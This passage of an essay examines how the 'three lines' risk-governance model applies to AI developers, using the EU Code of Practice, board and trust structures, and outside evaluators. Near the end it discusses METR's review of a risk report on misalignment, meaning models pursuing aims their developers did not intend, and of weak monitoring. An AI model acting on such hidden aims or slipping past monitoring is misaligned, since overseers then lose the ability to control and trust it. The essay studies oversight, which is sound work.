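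The lines' failures should transfer better to AI companies, because they arise from pay, status and control of information rather than from anything specific to lending. The incentive problem could even be worse there, since outsiders would bear much of the harm.

For these reasons, Schuett thinks an AI company should ask how to make the model effective rather than whether it is effective in general. A company could collect some evidence by planting known flaws in test reports and counting how many each line catches. If the first line missed 10 of 50 flaws and the second line missed 6 of those 10, the second line's miss rate would be 60%, as in the invented example. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 26% and 88%, so the company would have to repeat the exercise many times before relying on the result.

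## Judging whether an AI company has the three lines

A company can test its own lines by planting flaws in its reports, but outsiders must rely on what it publishes. The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, gives them a list of things to look for. Its Measure 8.1 covers responsibility for systemic risks, the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. The four responsibilities in it correspond to the board and the three lines, though the text never mentions the three lines model.

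### The European Union's four responsibilities

A company counts as having fulfilled Measure 8.1 if it meets four conditions, as appropriate for the risks its models pose:

- **Oversight.** A specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body oversees how the company handles systemic risk.
- **Ownership.** The executives who run research or product development manage the risks that this work creates. They assign parts of the job to the managers below them.
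- **Support and monitoring.** At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the risk work and conducts risk assessments. This executive must not also run research, product development or any other core business that may produce systemic risk.
- **Assurance.** Someone such as a chief audit executive gives the board assurance that the risk work is adequate, with the support of an internal audit function "or equivalent" and of outsiders where appropriate.

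The conditions are lighter for smaller companies, whose boards can assess the risk work themselves from time to time.

The Code is stricter than the IIA about the second line, because the IIA has let companies blend the first two lines since 2020. The Code is looser about the third line, where a sub-committee can hold the assurance role and Measure 8.1 doesn't specify who hires the auditors, sets their budget or can dismiss them. A company could arguably meet the condition with a head of audit whom the chief executive can fire.

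The Code also divides the work differently from Schuett, who proposes that research leads assess the risks of their own projects. In the invented dispute over break-in tests, the research lead's team chose the one-hour limit and a second-line analyst noticed it. Under the Code, the analyst's department would have run the tests, and it would have had less reason than the research lead's team to want a low score. But if it had made the same mistake, nobody else in management would have been responsible for finding it, so the company would have relied more on internal audit to catch it.

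Two further measures address weaknesses that contributed to the failure of HBOS. Measure 8.2 requires that the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without computing power, a risk team can't rerun a test, even if its head is very senior. Measure 8.3 concerns risk culture, and its suggested indicators include anonymous surveys on whether staff feel able to raise concerns. Outsiders seldom see evidence of a company's risk resources or its risk culture.

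Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among more than two dozen companies that had signed the Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains Measure 8.1. Meta refused to sign.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers to enforce the Act but not the Code. Ignoring Measure 8.1 doesn't in itself break the law, but a company that ignores it has to show in some other way that it is managing systemic risk. Even for a signatory, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

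The Commission's AI Office can also ask signatories for records of their key decisions about risk. The public gets at most a summary of a company's framework and model reports.

Earlier proposals for using the model outside finance were less specific. The playbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mentions that some industries have separate teams for development, risk management and auditing, but says that smaller organizations may find this impractical. In 2021, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that the UK government use the three lines to manage extreme risks, with a chief risk officer in the second line.

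### Applying the test to three developers

The table below applies the four responsibilities to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It relies on the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. "Not shown" means the documents cited in this section don't establish who does the work, though the company may have assigned it privately.

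| Responsibility | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The board's safety and risk committee | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Alphabet's board has an audit and compliance committee; its role in frontier AI risk is not shown |
| Ownership | Under the 2024 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to proceed | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision | Not shown |
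| Support and monitoring | The Responsible Scaling Officer, who in 2024 was also chief science officer | A Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations | Internal councils review safety plans; in 2025 the chief AGI scientist led one of them |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit; work on frontier AI risk not shown | An audit team whose work includes model governance; dangerous-capability evaluations not shown | Alphabet's internal audit; work on frontier AI risk not shown |

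Oversight is the easiest condition to confirm. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's safety and risk committee had two members in October 2026: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an Anthropic executive.

The three companies look weaker on separating research from the second line. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is supposed to make sure the company follows its safety policy, and in October 2024 it gave that post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. At OpenAI, according to Chen's report, the executive taking over safety would also run research. Shane Legg led Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council in 2025 while serving as the lab's chief AGI scientist. An executive who also runs research cannot meet the Code's condition. Each company may have given the Code's role to somebody else,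 and the AI Office could ask them whether they have.

Assurance is the hardest responsibility to confirm. All three companies have internal auditors or are recruiting them, but the evidence does not show that these auditors examine the tests on which a release depends. A company can also review itself without internal auditors. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic (2026) reported on how well it had followed the first version of its safety policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic concluded that these lapses posed minimal risk. The disclosure is useful, but Anthropic was judging its own mistakes. An internal auditor would have given the board a second opinion on the risk.

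### What a stock market listing adds

A stock exchange listing does not guarantee that a company has a third line. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares have traded since it completed its public offering on November 20, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), does not. Nasdaq proposed such a rule in 2013 and withdrew it the same year after companies objected. It does require an audit committee of independent directors, with some time to phase it in after an offering. Anthropic must therefore have directors who can receive an internal auditor's findings, but Nasdaq's rules do not require it to have an internal auditor.

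Anthropic is also exempt from some of Nasdaq's other governance rules. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls itself a "controlled company", a status KSL attributes to the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to elect most of the board. A controlled company doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors, and Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. The exemption doesn't cover the audit committee.

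Securities law adds a duty to report on controls over financial reporting, which explains why Anthropic was hiring people to design and test those controls. None of these rules requires anyone to check whether a model evaluation would detect a dangerous capability.

### Is Anthropic's board its third line?

Before these developments, the Anthropic safety researcher Samuel Bowman wrote in a 2024 post on what it would take to make very capable AI safe that the company's board "forms the third line in the three lines of defense model", with support from the trust and outside partners. The trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic. Bowman expected the board to bring an independent perspective to important safety decisions and to sign off on releases of new frontier models.

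One reader objected that the board was not independent. It consisted of two executives, an investor and one other person, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, was certainly involved in the plans the board was supposed to judge from outside. The trust, which could have corrected this, had no expertise in AI safety. Another reader replied that Bowman could fairly describe the board as it would be from November 2024, when its members would be the chief executive, one investor representative and three directors chosen by the trust.

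That forecast assumed that the trust would use its powers promptly, but it had been slow to do so. It gained the right to fill one board seat in fall 2023 but didn't fill it until May 2024. It gained the right to fill a second in July 2024 and still hadn't done so when the readers were arguing. Another critic doubted that new directors would change much unless they had well-developed views of their own on AI safety. The critic expected Anthropic's leaders to persuade directors without such views to defer to experts who agreed with the leaders.

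The board did move in the direction of the reply, though more slowly. When it created the trust, Anthropic said that the trust would elect a majority of directors within four years. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, set out the position on October 7, 2026, shortly before the listing:

| Who elects the directors | Seats | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Common shareholders | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
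| Preferred shareholders | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| The trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |

The trust controlled four of the seven seats but had filled only three, so its directors made up half of the six-member board. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties, so he would have decided the matter if the trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three had voted to release it.

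The listing changed who elects the remaining directors. Under the prospectus, the trust's directors make up a majority of the authorized seats, and a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the vote on the others. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

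The trust's membership supports his argument. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees: the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Stubbs. A fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive. The trustees are accomplished, but they would need expert help to judge a disputed evaluation.

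In the IIA's model, the third line is internal audit, which gives the board assurance to act on. A board can't be the third line, however independent its members are, though both sides of the 2024 argument asked whether Anthropic's board was independent enough to be one. The board Bowman described would also approve releases, which internal auditors must stay out of. The trust and the outside partners aren't the third line either, because the trust helps choose the governing body and the partners provide external assurance. Bowman's description therefore left Anthropic without a third line, which matches Schuett's finding a year earlier that the company seemed to have no internal audit team.

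A board without auditors depends on executives for its evidence, and even good evidence is not enough if the board cannot enforce its decisions. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and that he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

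### Can outsiders stand in for internal auditors?

In the fall of 2026, two developers gave outside evaluators much deeper access than before. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators' position differs from that of an internal auditor:

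| | Internal auditor in the IIA's model | METR staff at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever the audit requires | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Reporting | To the board, without going through executives | Reports that Anthropic cannot veto | Independent publication |
| Limits on publication | Reports normally stay inside the company | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

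The outsiders' published reports are harder for a board to ignore than an internal auditor's confidential ones. A board can ignore a confidential report without anyone outside noticing, as HBOS's audit committee largely did with its "red" ratings.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. The METR staff have similar access but less authority, because a bank supervisor can order a bank to change, while METR can only publish and persuade. The arrangement is not typical even at Anthropic, whose other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

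METR's first major test of this kind of scrutiny was its review of part of Anthropic's risk report, published on October 20. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

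This is close to what a good auditor would tell a board. The conclusion is reassuring, but the reasoning behind it implies that the conclusion may not hold as models improve. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review also shows the limits of an outsider's report. It assessed a risk but did not establish who at Anthropic should have noticed the weak monitoring or whether anyone had told the board. It appeared about three months after the date the claim applied to. According to Anthropic (2026), the company publishes risk reports every three to six months, so the next one could already be due when a review of the last one comes out. An internal auditor could report a weakness to the directors as soon as it was found, and later check that managers had fixed it.

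Anthropic has given its governing bodies some control over outside reviews. It sends its risk reports to the board and the trust. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an external review, and reviewers have needed its approval. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans to have at least one reviewer who is expert, credible, candid and disinterested once its models can automate or greatly speed up AI research. The trust's approval gives reviewers some protection from executives who would prefer friendlier ones, although Anthropic still selects them. Approving a reviewer for one report is also a narrower power than hiring an auditor and agreeing a plan for the year.

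Schuett wants both internal and external auditors, because executives can win over the internal ones and the external ones usually get only a snapshot of the company. Embedded assessors can watch a company over months, but they may also become more like insiders, reluctant to offend colleagues or lose access.

Outsiders could take over more of the third line's work if the board, rather than management, hired them, approved their plan and received their findings without redactions. Gomez and colleagues already allow an outside firm to do internal audit on similar terms. The company would still need someone inside to follow up on the findings after the outsiders moved on to the next model.
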